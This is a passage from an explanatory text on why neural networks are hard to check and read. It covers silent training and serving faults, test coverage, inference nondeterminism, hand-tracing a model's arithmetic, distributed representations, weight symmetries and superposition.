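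Forgetting to reset the gradients does more damage. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the stored one until the program clears it, so without a reset each step uses the sum of all the gradients so far. Suppose the single weight w from the previous section has a loss of w², a starting value of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. In the correct program, w shrinks by a fifth at each step. Without the reset, w is almost zero after three steps, so someone who stopped both programs there would think the faulty one learned faster. But w then overshoots and keeps swinging between about −1 and 1, and the loss drops nearly to zero and climbs back about every seven steps.

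### Where silent faults occur

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors from bug reports, forums and company accounts. The user's code and the training libraries each caused 32 per cent of them. The rest came from mathematical routines (12 per cent), hardware and its drivers (12 per cent), compilers (8 per cent) and other sources. The collection includes only errors that somebody noticed and explained, so we cannot tell from it how many go undiscovered.

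One of them affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 processors over three and a half months. The software split most of the model's layers among several processors, but gave each processor its own copy of a few small layers. The copies were supposed to stay identical, but an error in the step that limits the size of gradients applied the limit to only one copy of each layer, and the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the damage would have become obvious only when engineers merged the copies into one file. They noticed it after 10 days, while investigating something else, and needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the harm. When Jiang's team reproduced the error in a small model, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000.

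The team's tool, TrainCheck, checks for such errors during training. It infers rules from programs known to work. For example, copies of a layer must stay identical, and resetting the gradients must leave them at zero or empty. It then reports any training step that breaks a rule. Of 20 real errors that the team reproduced, TrainCheck detected 18, each within one step of the error taking effect. Conventional monitors, which look for odd patterns in the loss and accuracy, detected two. In both cases, the network had stopped learning.

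Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, looked for faults in Megatron-LM, widely used software for training a network across many processors. Their tool runs one training step and compares the intermediate numbers with those from a simpler program on a single processor. The two sets of numbers never agree exactly, because the programs round differently. TTrace estimates how much disagreement is normal by running the simpler program again with inputs altered by about the size of a rounding error, then measuring how much the results change at each stage. A much larger difference suggests a fault. TTrace detected 11 known faults and found three new ones. One fault made the software look up the wrong numbers for some words when it split the table of words among processors. An engineer watching the loss would have waited 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to see a difference of 3 per cent.

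Gwardys's tool, torchtest2, runs 18 quick checks on a network before training, using a single batch (a small group of examples that the network processes together). Gwardys inserted silent faults into 191 networks of kinds not used to develop the tool, and torchtest2 detected 78 per cent of them. A commonly recommended test, training the network on one batch to see whether the loss falls, detected 22 per cent on its own.

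The results for real faults were less encouraging. Gwardys took nine silent faults from a collection of Stack Overflow questions and 18 from TrainCheck's public files, and judged that a tool that examines only the network could detect six of the 27. The other 21 were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop, data preparation, or communication between processors. A reviewer who reads only the code that defines the network will therefore miss most of the places where silent faults occur.

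Reading the whole source program is not enough either, because other software translates it into instructions for the processor. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites a network's program to run faster. Of the problems that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority over a year, 19.2 per cent were cases where the compiler silently made a network's output wrong. One such fault prevented the language model OLMo from training properly. Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8 per cent of the compiler faults in a benchmark.

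Tools that look for these mistakes have trouble recognising a wrong answer. Many run the same operation on two types of processor and compare the results, which misses any fault that makes both results wrong in the same way. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a language model to write a specific test for each operation, based on past bug reports. They found 31 previously unknown silent faults in PyTorch. About three-quarters had been there for more than three years, and the two-processor comparison would have missed 96 per cent.

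### Three faults in a running system

Silent faults can also appear after training, in the software that runs a finished network. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three that overlapped in August and early September and made some of Claude's answers worse. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how servers shared the load raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The second, a configuration error, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a word in Thai.

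The third fault was in a compiler. Claude's software used a fast, approximate routine to find the most probable candidates for the next token. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled routine sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround for a different problem, added in December 2024, had accidentally hidden this. In August 2025 engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. A reviewer would have had little reason to object, since the new code corrected a real error in precision and the workaround no longer seemed necessary. The fault was also hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after the routine and whether debugging tools were on.

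Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Why test coverage says little

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during at least one test. Testing the second-largest function on the list 4, 9, 7, 2 does not run the line for a first number that is at least as large as the second, or the line for a later number that is larger than the largest so far. A mistake in either line would go unnoticed. Adding the list 5, 3, 8 runs both. Measuring coverage shows which lines no test has run, but even full coverage does not prove that a program is correct.

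A typical network's code has few such alternatives. Every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, so almost any input runs every line. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks for tasks such as recognising images, steering cars and detecting malicious software. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of every network's code.

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. With outputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs activated at most 34 per cent of the neurons in any network tested, and 1.5 per cent or less in three large image classifiers. The team then built a program that altered inputs to activate more neurons and to make similar networks disagree, and it found thousands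 of errors. In one, a steering network correctly steered left when given a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version.

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, turned out to be a poor guide to how thorough the tests are. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) used just two inputs to reach 100 per cent coverage of a small network for handwritten digits, with an activation threshold of zero, and then went on to find many more errors. A line of code that has not run is an obvious gap in testing, but activating a neuron once does not test it thoroughly, because its effect on the result depends on the size of its output and on what the other neurons are doing, and one activation tests only one of these combinations.

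Researchers have since proposed finer measures, such as counting combinations of neurons or dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares several. For the same small digit network and 10,000 test images, neuron coverage was 100 per cent with a threshold of zero and 24 per cent with a threshold of 0.75. A measure that counts only outputs outside the range seen in training gave 0.87 per cent, which shows that the test images were very similar to the training images. Usman and colleagues write that it is still unclear which measure, if any, can show that a network has been tested enough.

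### Same program, same weights, different outputs

An engineer who compares two runs of a network to look for a silent fault may find that the results differ even when there is no fault. Computers store most numbers in a network to a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, which sum to exactly 1012. Going from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. If it adds the first pair and the second pair separately, it gets 1000 and 8, then rounds their sum from 1008 to 1010.

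Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why a language model can produce slightly different numbers for the same question. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. To keep the processor busy, the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The server would still return identical results for an identical set of requests. Thinking Machines points out that the usual forward pass of a language model does not depend on the order in which parallel parts of a processor finish, which many engineers had blamed for the differences.

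To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model with public weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The software always chose the most probable token, without deliberate randomness. The model still gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but the model chooses each token based on the text before it, so answers that differ by one token can go on to differ more.

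Thinking Machines then replaced the routines for the affected sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new routines. Most services accept the variation, so two different answers from the same model are not evidence of a fault. Engineers who compare outputs therefore need a measure of normal variation, as TTrace has.

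### What code review catches

A reviewer can catch a silent fault if the code conflicts with something the reviewer knows. Doubled softmax and missing resets are examples. Another is a fault that torchtest2 found in GCViT, an image classifier in a popular library. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives each window a summary of the whole image. For two images with two windows each, the windows were ordered 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code used `repeat`, which ordered the summaries 1, 2, 1, 2. Some windows therefore received the summary of a different image, and the network's output for one image depended on which others were in the batch. Changing `repeat` to `repeat_interleave` fixed the fault. A reader could have spotted it, but only by knowing what both functions do and how another part of the program had arranged the windows.

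In Amazon's tests of three training systems and five models, Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. A coding agent that read the code while preparing the tests was the first to find four of the 61, counting one that came to light in a trial run. Two of those four were silent, including the swapped rows and columns in gpt-oss-20b. Checks that compared part of the training process with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems, and full training runs were the first to find one. The agent was not carrying out a thorough review, so a careful reader might have found more. Reading was much more useful after a check had failed, when 50 of the 61 investigations traced the problem to the code responsible.

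Reviewers therefore do best to run checks as well as read the code, especially checks whose correct result they know in advance. The faults in this table come from the softmax example and the work of Gwardys and Wen and colleagues.

| Check | A fault it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the starting loss with its expected value | Swapped rows and columns: 17.08, not 1.48 | Doubled softmax, which starts at the correct 2.30 |
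| Train on one batch until the loss is close to zero | Doubled softmax, which cannot get below 1.46 | Mixing between examples, which does not stop the loss falling |
| Replace one example in a batch and see whether the outputs for the others change | The wrong image summaries in GCViT | Data scrambled within a single example |
| Compare the prepared training text with the model's official format | A missing end-of-reply token, so that training did not teach the model to stop | Errors in the calculation itself |
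| Compare one training step with a trusted program | Some gradients eight times too large | Faults that need many steps to appear |
| Save a run, reload it and compare the two states | A lost step count, which changed the later loss by up to 3.7 per cent | Errors present before the save |

For an untrained classifier, the expected starting loss is the logarithm of the number of classes, as in the softmax example. For an already trained model, the engineer needs to measure the expected loss on a working copy. Comparing training steps also requires a second program that engineers have reason to trust, and new designs may not have one. When Wen's team tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they did not judge its layers because no independent version of its training calculation was available.

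## Following the calculation step by step

A reader who has checked the program for mistakes and has the trained weights can follow the program literally, doing the arithmetic by hand from one input through to the output. Each step is a multiplication, an addition or something nearly as simple. The number of steps depends mainly on the number of weights.

### Counting the steps

In microgpt, multiplying by a table takes one multiply-and-add step per weight. For each character, the four attention tables take 1,024 steps, the two middle tables take 2,048 and the output table takes 432, for a total of 3,504. The other two tables need almost no arithmetic, because the program only copies one row from each, for the character and for its position, and adds the two rows.

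Attention also needs steps that involve no weights. The program compares the current character with itself and with every earlier one, using 16 multiply-and-adds each time, and then uses another 16 per character to combine the results. This adds 32 steps for the first character of a text and 512 for the sixteenth. The formula for attention in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), a paper on a new network design, gives the same 1,024 + 512 for a text of 16 characters.

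To process "emma", microgpt makes five passes, one for the start marker and one for each letter. Together they take exactly 18,000 steps, not counting a few hundred smaller operations per pass, such as the exponentials in softmax. A person with a pocket calculator, taking ten seconds per step, would need nearly ten hours for one character and 50 hours for the name.

For larger models, engineers estimate the amount of calculation by counting two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active weight and each token. The formula for attention in *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) gives the same figure. The estimate counts only active weights because many recent models use only some of their weights at a time. One example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026)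 describes it as the largest open-weight model at the time. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, mostly in blocks called experts. The model selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion weights are active.

One token therefore takes 208 billion operations, or 104 billion multiply-and-add steps. A person doing one step every ten seconds, without breaks, would need about 33,000 years. A page of 500 words is roughly 700 tokens and would take 23 million years. A smaller model does not help much. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights, 49 billion of them active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*), so one of its tokens would take about 15,500 years.

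### Lipton's test

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggested that for a person to understand a model fully, they should be able to take the input and the weights and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton calls this kind of transparency simulatability. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacities are limited enough that people could disagree only by a few orders of magnitude. Kimi K3 is not simulatable even if the limit is a decade, while microgpt, at ten hours a character, is a borderline case.

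People have trouble with much smaller networks than microgpt. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 online participants to work out the yes-or-no answer of a network with a handful of ReLUs. A form listed every weight and had a blank for every result, so the task needed only arithmetic. Of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best, 556 (60 per cent) got the right answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some took more than half an hour. With a decision tree, a kind of flow chart, 717 got the right answer. The participants earned $3.50 each and many may not have understood the instructions, so the study is better evidence about ordinary users than about patient specialists.

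A finished trace has some uses. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check that a program calculated a client's risk score correctly, and a trace would show whether it did. Someone who completed a trace for Kimi K3 would know which token the model gave the highest probability after one particular text, along with every product that contributed to the result. But the lawyer might also want to argue that the score would have changed if one fact about the client had been slightly different, and the trace may be little help with that.

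### Why one trace says little about the next

After the first question, Slack's team also asked participants for the same network's answer when one input was slightly changed. Participants could see their earlier working, but the form had no blanks for redoing it. Of the 930 answers, 499 (54 per cent) were right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With the decision tree, 719 were right. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, since many participants were consulting working that contained their own mistakes.

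A correct trace of the first calculation would sometimes have been enough to answer the new question. In one example from the study, the inputs were −85 and −17, and the last three neurons had sums of about −221, −85 and −1 before ReLU replaced them all with zero. The output was then a constant, −4.78, which meant "no". The new question changed −85 to −89. The neuron at −1 had weights of zero, so its sum could not change, and the change in input was too small to raise the other two sums above zero. The answer therefore had to stay the same. A larger change might have raised one of those sums above zero, and then the trace would no longer have applied.

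The general rule is easiest to see with two inputs, a and b, and two ReLUs:

```
first  = ReLU(a - b)
second = ReLU(a + b - 6)
output = 3 * first - 2 * second
```

Each neuron is either on and passes its sum along, or off and outputs zero. For any pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, in which a and b are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added.

| Neurons that are on | When this happens | Output |
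|---|---|---|
| Neither | a ≤ b and a + b ≤ 6 | 0 |
| First only | a > b and a + b ≤ 6 | 3a − 3b |
| Second only | a ≤ b and a + b > 6 | 12 − 2a − 2b |
| Both | a > b and a + b > 6 | a − 5b + 12 |

With a = 2 and b = 1, the first neuron gives 1, the second gives 0 and the output is 3. The −2 in the last line multiplies that zero, so it does not affect the output. Each increase of 1 in a adds 3 to the output until a reaches 5. After that, the second neuron is on, and each increase adds only 1. If a is 10, the formula from the first trace gives 27, but the network returns 17.

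Adding a third neuron, ReLU(b − 2), raises the maximum number of patterns to eight. Only seven can occur, because if b is at most 2 and a is no larger than b, their sum cannot exceed 6. In general, n ReLUs have at most 2 to the power n patterns, which is 1,024 for ten of them and about 18 billion billion for the 64 in microgpt. The true limit for microgpt is lower, since all 64 take the same 16 numbers as input. Each neuron divides the 16-dimensional space of possible values in two with a flat cut through its centre, and 64 such cuts can make at most about 350 trillion pieces. Running microgpt on every name in its list would take at most about 510,000 passes, and each pass falls in one piece, so the names may reach only a small fraction of the pieces.

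In a complete transformer, the formula is not linear even when the pattern of active ReLUs is fixed, because attention multiplies activations by one another. Karpathy used ReLU to keep microgpt simple, but many models, including GPT-2, use a smooth curve instead. In those models the formula changes gradually from one input to the next, so a trace is exact for the input traced and only approximate for similar ones.

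A reader also cannot save much work by reusing an old trace of a network. The second-largest function takes the same branches if the 7 in the list 4, 9, 7, 2 becomes a 6. But changing the latest letter in microgpt normally changes all 16 numbers that represent it, and the reader has to redo all 3,504 steps. Each pass uses 3,536 of the 4,192 weights, and the rest are rows for other letters and positions. Kimi K3 uses less than 4 per cent of its weights for a token, but it may send a different token to different experts, and a trace of the first token does not show what those experts' weights do.

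### Whether size is the whole difficulty

Large size and varied behavior across inputs do not fully explain why networks are hard to read. In the second-largest function, each number after the opening comparison can be a new largest, a new second largest or neither, so a list of 40 numbers can take the function along any of 2 × 3³⁸ paths. That is more than two billion billion, far above the limit of 350 trillion pieces for microgpt's ReLUs. Yet a reader does not have to check each path, because one statement about what `first` and `second` contain holds after every step on all of them.

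Long calculations can be just as easy to understand. Merge sort, a standard way to put numbers in order, splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Sorting a billion numbers needs about 30 rounds of merging and up to 30 billion comparisons, which would take a person about 9,500 years at ten seconds per comparison. But a list of one number is already in order, and merging two ordered lists gives an ordered list, so the final list must be in order. A student who knows what the merging step is for can follow this argument in a few minutes.

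Merge sort on a billion numbers therefore fails Lipton's test, although programmers understand it completely. It does better on another of Lipton's criteria, decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Microgpt is nearly the opposite, because a patient person could step through one prediction but could not say what most of the steps were for. Making a network smaller reduces the number of steps without explaining their purpose.

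In ordinary software, programmers supply many of those explanations through the names they choose. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, contrasts a variable called "last_character_typed" with the numbers in a network, which developers can identify only by their position. The tables in microgpt have names, such as `attn_wq` and `mlp_fc1`, but these names show only where in the calculation each table is used.

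### A chip without its descriptions

Processors also have far too many parts to follow. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* puts the largest computing systems at around a million billion transistors. It counts them as understood in the sense that engineers designed them to have certain features and can change those features. An engineer working on a processor's adding circuit needs to know what numbers go in and what should come out, and can ignore most of the other transistors.

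Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, investigated how much people could learn about a chip without such descriptions. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. It has 3,510 transistors, fewer than the number of weights in microgpt. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out every connection, which made it possible to simulate every transistor's state at every moment. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

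In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three. A smaller group affected only some games. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which a game may or may not need while it starts up, but a careless investigator might have concluded that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". In another analysis, the activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but none of the five examples they examined was directly involved in setting it.

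Other methods did find real features of the chip. An analysis that summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals detected the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But none of the results came close to a textbook account, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses named modules to store or combine numbers. Engineers know how each module's output depends on its input and how the module is built, from transistors to logic gates and from logic gates to adders.

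Like the owner of a network's files, Jonas and Kording had a complete record of the system and could alter any part of it, so their results are good evidence that such access is not enough. They are weaker evidence that nobody could recover the modules. The games used many functions at once, and Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also think someone who understood binary numbers might succeed by looking specifically for an adder. That person would know that the chip's designers had included one, but someone studying a trained network does not know in advance whether its calculation divides into such modules at all.

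### Conventional software that nobody has read

Large conventional programs can also be too large for a person to follow. Lipton similarly observes that rule lists and decision trees, which people usually consider transparent, can be less transparent than a compact neural network if they are long or deep enough. Few people are likely to have read all 615,000 lines of the X repository that Bekavac and Mayer examined. Conventional software of that size fails Lipton's test as badly as many networks do.

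The reply shows that other programs can also be too large to read, but engineers seldom need to read a whole program. Someone who wants to know how X treats muted words can look for the filter that removes them, trace its inputs and outputs, and ignore most of the other code. Marcus cites the researcher Léon Bottou, who observed in 2015 that aircraft designers build complicated systems out of simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, and that machine learning had no comparable guarantees.

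Descriptions of software can also be wrong, as one was for a faulty compiled routine in Claude's software. But the routine was supposed to find the most probable tokens, so once engineers had isolated it, they could tell that its results were wrong. No one has specified what the fifth neuron in microgpt's middle layer should output after "emm". Old software can gradually become similarly unspecified if programmers add behavior to its functions without documenting it and maintainers have to run it to find out what a change will do.

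## Why single weights seldom have a readable meaning

A reader who cannot follow a network's whole calculation can seldom understand it piece by piece either, by learning what each weight is for. That approach does work for the formula that predicts the price of a flat, where one number is the value of an extra square metre. Connectionists, who studied neural networks as models of the mind in the 1980s, gave one of the first explanations of why it seldom works for a network.

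### Concepts as patterns over many neurons

A network would be easiest to read if each neuron stood for one concept, such as "dog" or "yesterday", and each weight measured how strongly two concepts are associated. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky argued that such a network would be too weak for tasks such as answering questions or judging grammar. He proposed that a concept is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and that each neuron takes part in many patterns. He credits this idea, called distributed representation, to earlier work by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland, David Rumelhart and others.

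One of his examples is a network that Rumelhart and McClelland built in 1986 to produce the past tense of English verbs. People would describe the task using words such as "go" and "went", but the network represented each word as a pattern over many phonetic features. One feature was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A neuron for that feature responded to many verbs, and no neuron stood for "go".

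Rumelhart and McClelland chose those features, borrowing from linguistics, so a reader could look up what each input neuron stood for. There is no such list for the neurons between the input and the output, because training sets their weights.

Smolensky called the activity of a single neuron a subsymbol, because it is a small part of what a symbol such as a word would stand for. He argued that in a sub-symbolic system, the exact rules hold only among the neurons. A formula determines each neuron's activation from its inputs and weights, but any description in terms of concepts has to be incomplete, informal or approximate. For example, "the network adds -ed to regular verbs" might be a useful summary that fails for some verbs. Smolensky compared the conceptual description to classical mechanics and the exact one to quantum mechanics, which classical mechanics approximates well.

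He presented this as a hypothesis about human intuition and thought that a serious test was at least ten years away. But philosophers now describe deep networks in much the same terms. Ratti (2026) writes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that many neurons can represent one feature and each neuron helps to represent many, whereas most parts of an ordinary scientific model stand for something specific. This matters most to biologists who want a network to explain how a cancer develops, because they need to match its parts to genes and processes, which Ratti considers impossible for the large models that perform best. It matters less to those who only want to sort tumours into types, since they can compare the network's answers with clinical measurements.

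### The objection that thoughts have parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that connectionists had left out the structure of thought. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this systematicity, and their explanation is that people build both thoughts from the same parts. A conventional program can work this way. The expression "A and B" contains "A", so a single rule, "from P and Q, write P", covers every case. In a network, activity in a neuron for "A and B" can cause activity in a neuron for "A", but neither neuron is part of the other, so the network needs a separate connection for every such pair.

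Spreading each concept over several neurons does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by activating three features: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. To represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", it activates six. But "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally" activates the same six, so the network represents both sentences identically. Adding a feature for each combination would take roughly as many features as there are sentences.

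Smolensky's answer was the tensor product, which he described in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987). Each role in a sentence has a pattern, each person has a pattern, and a set of neurons holds the products of the two, as *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) explains. For example, John's pattern could be (1, 1) and the girl's (1, −1), and the pattern for the role of lover could be (2, 1) and for the role of loved (1, −2). Multiplying each number for the role by each number for the person gives four products, one per neuron. The pattern for a sentence is the sum of the patterns for each pairing of a role with a person.

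| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The girl as loved | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| "John loves the girl" | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| "The girl loves John" | 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

A later layer recovers the lover by doubling the first two activations and adding the last two to them. For "John loves the girl" the result is 5, 5, which is five times John's pattern. For the other sentence it is 5, −5, which is five times the girl's. The same weights work for any name, so the network has the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Yet no neuron stands for John or for the lover, and neurons 1 and 3 have the same activations for both sentences.

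Fodor was not persuaded, and he and Brian McLaughlin responded with a chapter subtitled "Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work" in *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Mind*, edited by Horgan and Tienson. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, a true symbol structure has to contain its parts, but the four numbers for a sentence do not contain John's pattern as a separate piece.

Current language models handle sentences like these easily, but that does not settle the dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a symbol-processing program, as transistors do, and argued only that the symbols would then explain its behavior. If they are right about language models, a reader could in principle find exact rules relating symbols at some level above the neurons, but a single weight would still mean no more than a single transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied.

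### The same network with different weights

A weight's value also depends on arbitrary choices that have no effect on what the network does. The network with two ReLUs from the previous section shows this:

```
first  = ReLU(a - b)
second = ReLU(a + b - 6)
output = 3 * first - 2 * second
```

If a is 10 and b is 1, the neurons give 9 and 5, and the output is 27 − 10 = 17. Here is another network:

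```
first  = ReLU(0.1 * a + 0.1 * b - 0.6)
second = ReLU(2 * a - 2 * b)
output = -20 * first + 1.5 * second
```

For the same inputs, the neurons give 0.5 and 18, and the output is −10 + 27 = 17. The two networks give the same output for every a and b, even though every weight differs from the one in the same position in the other network.

Two changes turn the first network into the second. One swaps the neurons, which does not affect the output because the order of terms in a sum does not matter. The other rescales them. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so halving the weight on that output cancels the change. The same works for any positive multiplier, such as the 0.1 used for the other neuron.

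A reader can learn little from seeing only the number 3 in the first network, because an equivalent network could have almost any number in the same position. In every version, however, one neuron compares a with b by giving them opposite weights of equal size, and that neuron raises the output. Finding these facts requires looking at several weights together.

Microgpt's 64 ReLUs can be put in about 10⁸⁹ different orders, and each can be rescaled by its own multiplier, with only small rounding differences in the outputs. In networks that use a smooth curve in place of ReLU, the units can still be reordered this way but generally can't be rescaled.

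Attention in a model like microgpt allows even more freedom to change the weights without changing the result. To score how relevant one letter is to another, the program multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. For the lists 3, 4 and 1, 2, the score is 3 + 8 = 11. If different weights produced the lists −4, 3 and −2, 1, the score would be 8 + 3 = 11 again. The new lists are the old ones turned by 90 degrees, and turning both lists by the same angle always preserves the score. At 45 degrees, each new number is an equal mixture of the two old ones, so even the positions in the list have no fixed meaning.

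This freedom alone does not make a network unreadable. Programmers can rename the variables in an ordinary program or reorder its functions without making it harder to understand for someone willing to work out what each part does. A reader of a network could adopt a convention, such as rescaling every ReLU until its largest incoming weight is 1, which would turn 2a − 2b back into a − b. The reader would then be studying whole neurons, and might hope that each neuron has a meaning even if its weights do not.

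### More features than neurons

Neurons often do not have a single meaning either, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. A feature, in this sense, is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction among its activations. With two neurons, the activations are a point in a plane, and a feature can be an arrow in that plane. If only two features matter, they can lie at right angles, with one neuron for each. To store a third, the network can place the arrows 120 degrees apart:

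```
A = ( 1.00,  0.00)
B = (-0.50,  0.87)
C = (-0.50, -0.87)
```

When a feature is active, the network adds its arrow to the two activations. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. If only A is active, the activations are 1 and 0. Reading A gives 1, as it should, but reading B or C gives −0.5 instead of zero, an error called interference. Here, a ReLU removes the interference because both readings are negative.

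| Active features | Activations | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.00 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.50, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.50, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.00, 0.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the network recovers everything perfectly. With two, it recovers both at half strength, and with three they cancel out completely.

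The alternative to the three arrows is to store two features exactly and always make the same best guess about the third. Which method has the smaller error depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the sum of the three squared errors averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the three arrows and p(1 − p) for the alternative.

| How often each feature is active | Average error, three arrows | Average error, two exact features and a guess |
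|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1 time in 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

For features active one time in 100, the arrows reduce the error about 65-fold. Most properties of a text are at least that rare. Few sentences mention Thailand, contain a line of Python or quote a legal statute, and very few do all three. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) trained small networks to compress and rebuild lists of features, and found that training produced arrangements like this one when features were rarely active. Storing features in overlapping directions is called superposition.

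Larger networks can do this with much less interference. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, at most 10,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so. Suppose each feature's direction is a random list of 10,000 plus and minus signs, scaled to length 1. The interference between two features is then the share of positions where their signs agree minus the share where they differ, and its size is typically about 0.01. It would exceed 0.1 in either direction only if the signs agreed in more than 5,500 positions or fewer than 4,500, which is as unlikely as getting that many heads in 10,000 coin tosses. Even with 70 billion directions chosen this way, most likely no pair would exceed 0.1, so all of them would be within six degrees of perpendicular to one another.

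The limit on how many features can be active at once is much stricter, because small errors add up. The interference in a reading is typically about 0.1 with 100 other features active, and about 1 with 10,000, which is as large as the signal.

Superposition makes a weight hard to read even when the reader knows which neurons it connects. In the three-feature example, a later neuron that detects B has incoming weights of −0.5 and 0.87. It needs the −0.5, which multiplies the first neuron's activation, to detect B, and a detector for C has the same weight on the first neuron. Because the first neuron's activation is 1 when A is active, a reader might wrongly conclude that the later neuron exists partly to rule out A. When thousands of features are spread over thousands of neurons, each weight contributes slightly to many features. Researchers have therefore developed methods that look for better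 units than single weights, such as directions or groups of weights.

### Testing when one weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published in July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim directly tested how often a single weight has a describable role. They studied four small transformers. Two were sparse, meaning that training had forced about 98 or 99 per cent of their weights to be exactly zero; one handled Python code and the other simple stories. The third was an ordinary, dense network with the same structure and training text as the story model. The fourth was Pythia-70m, a dense language model trained on general text.

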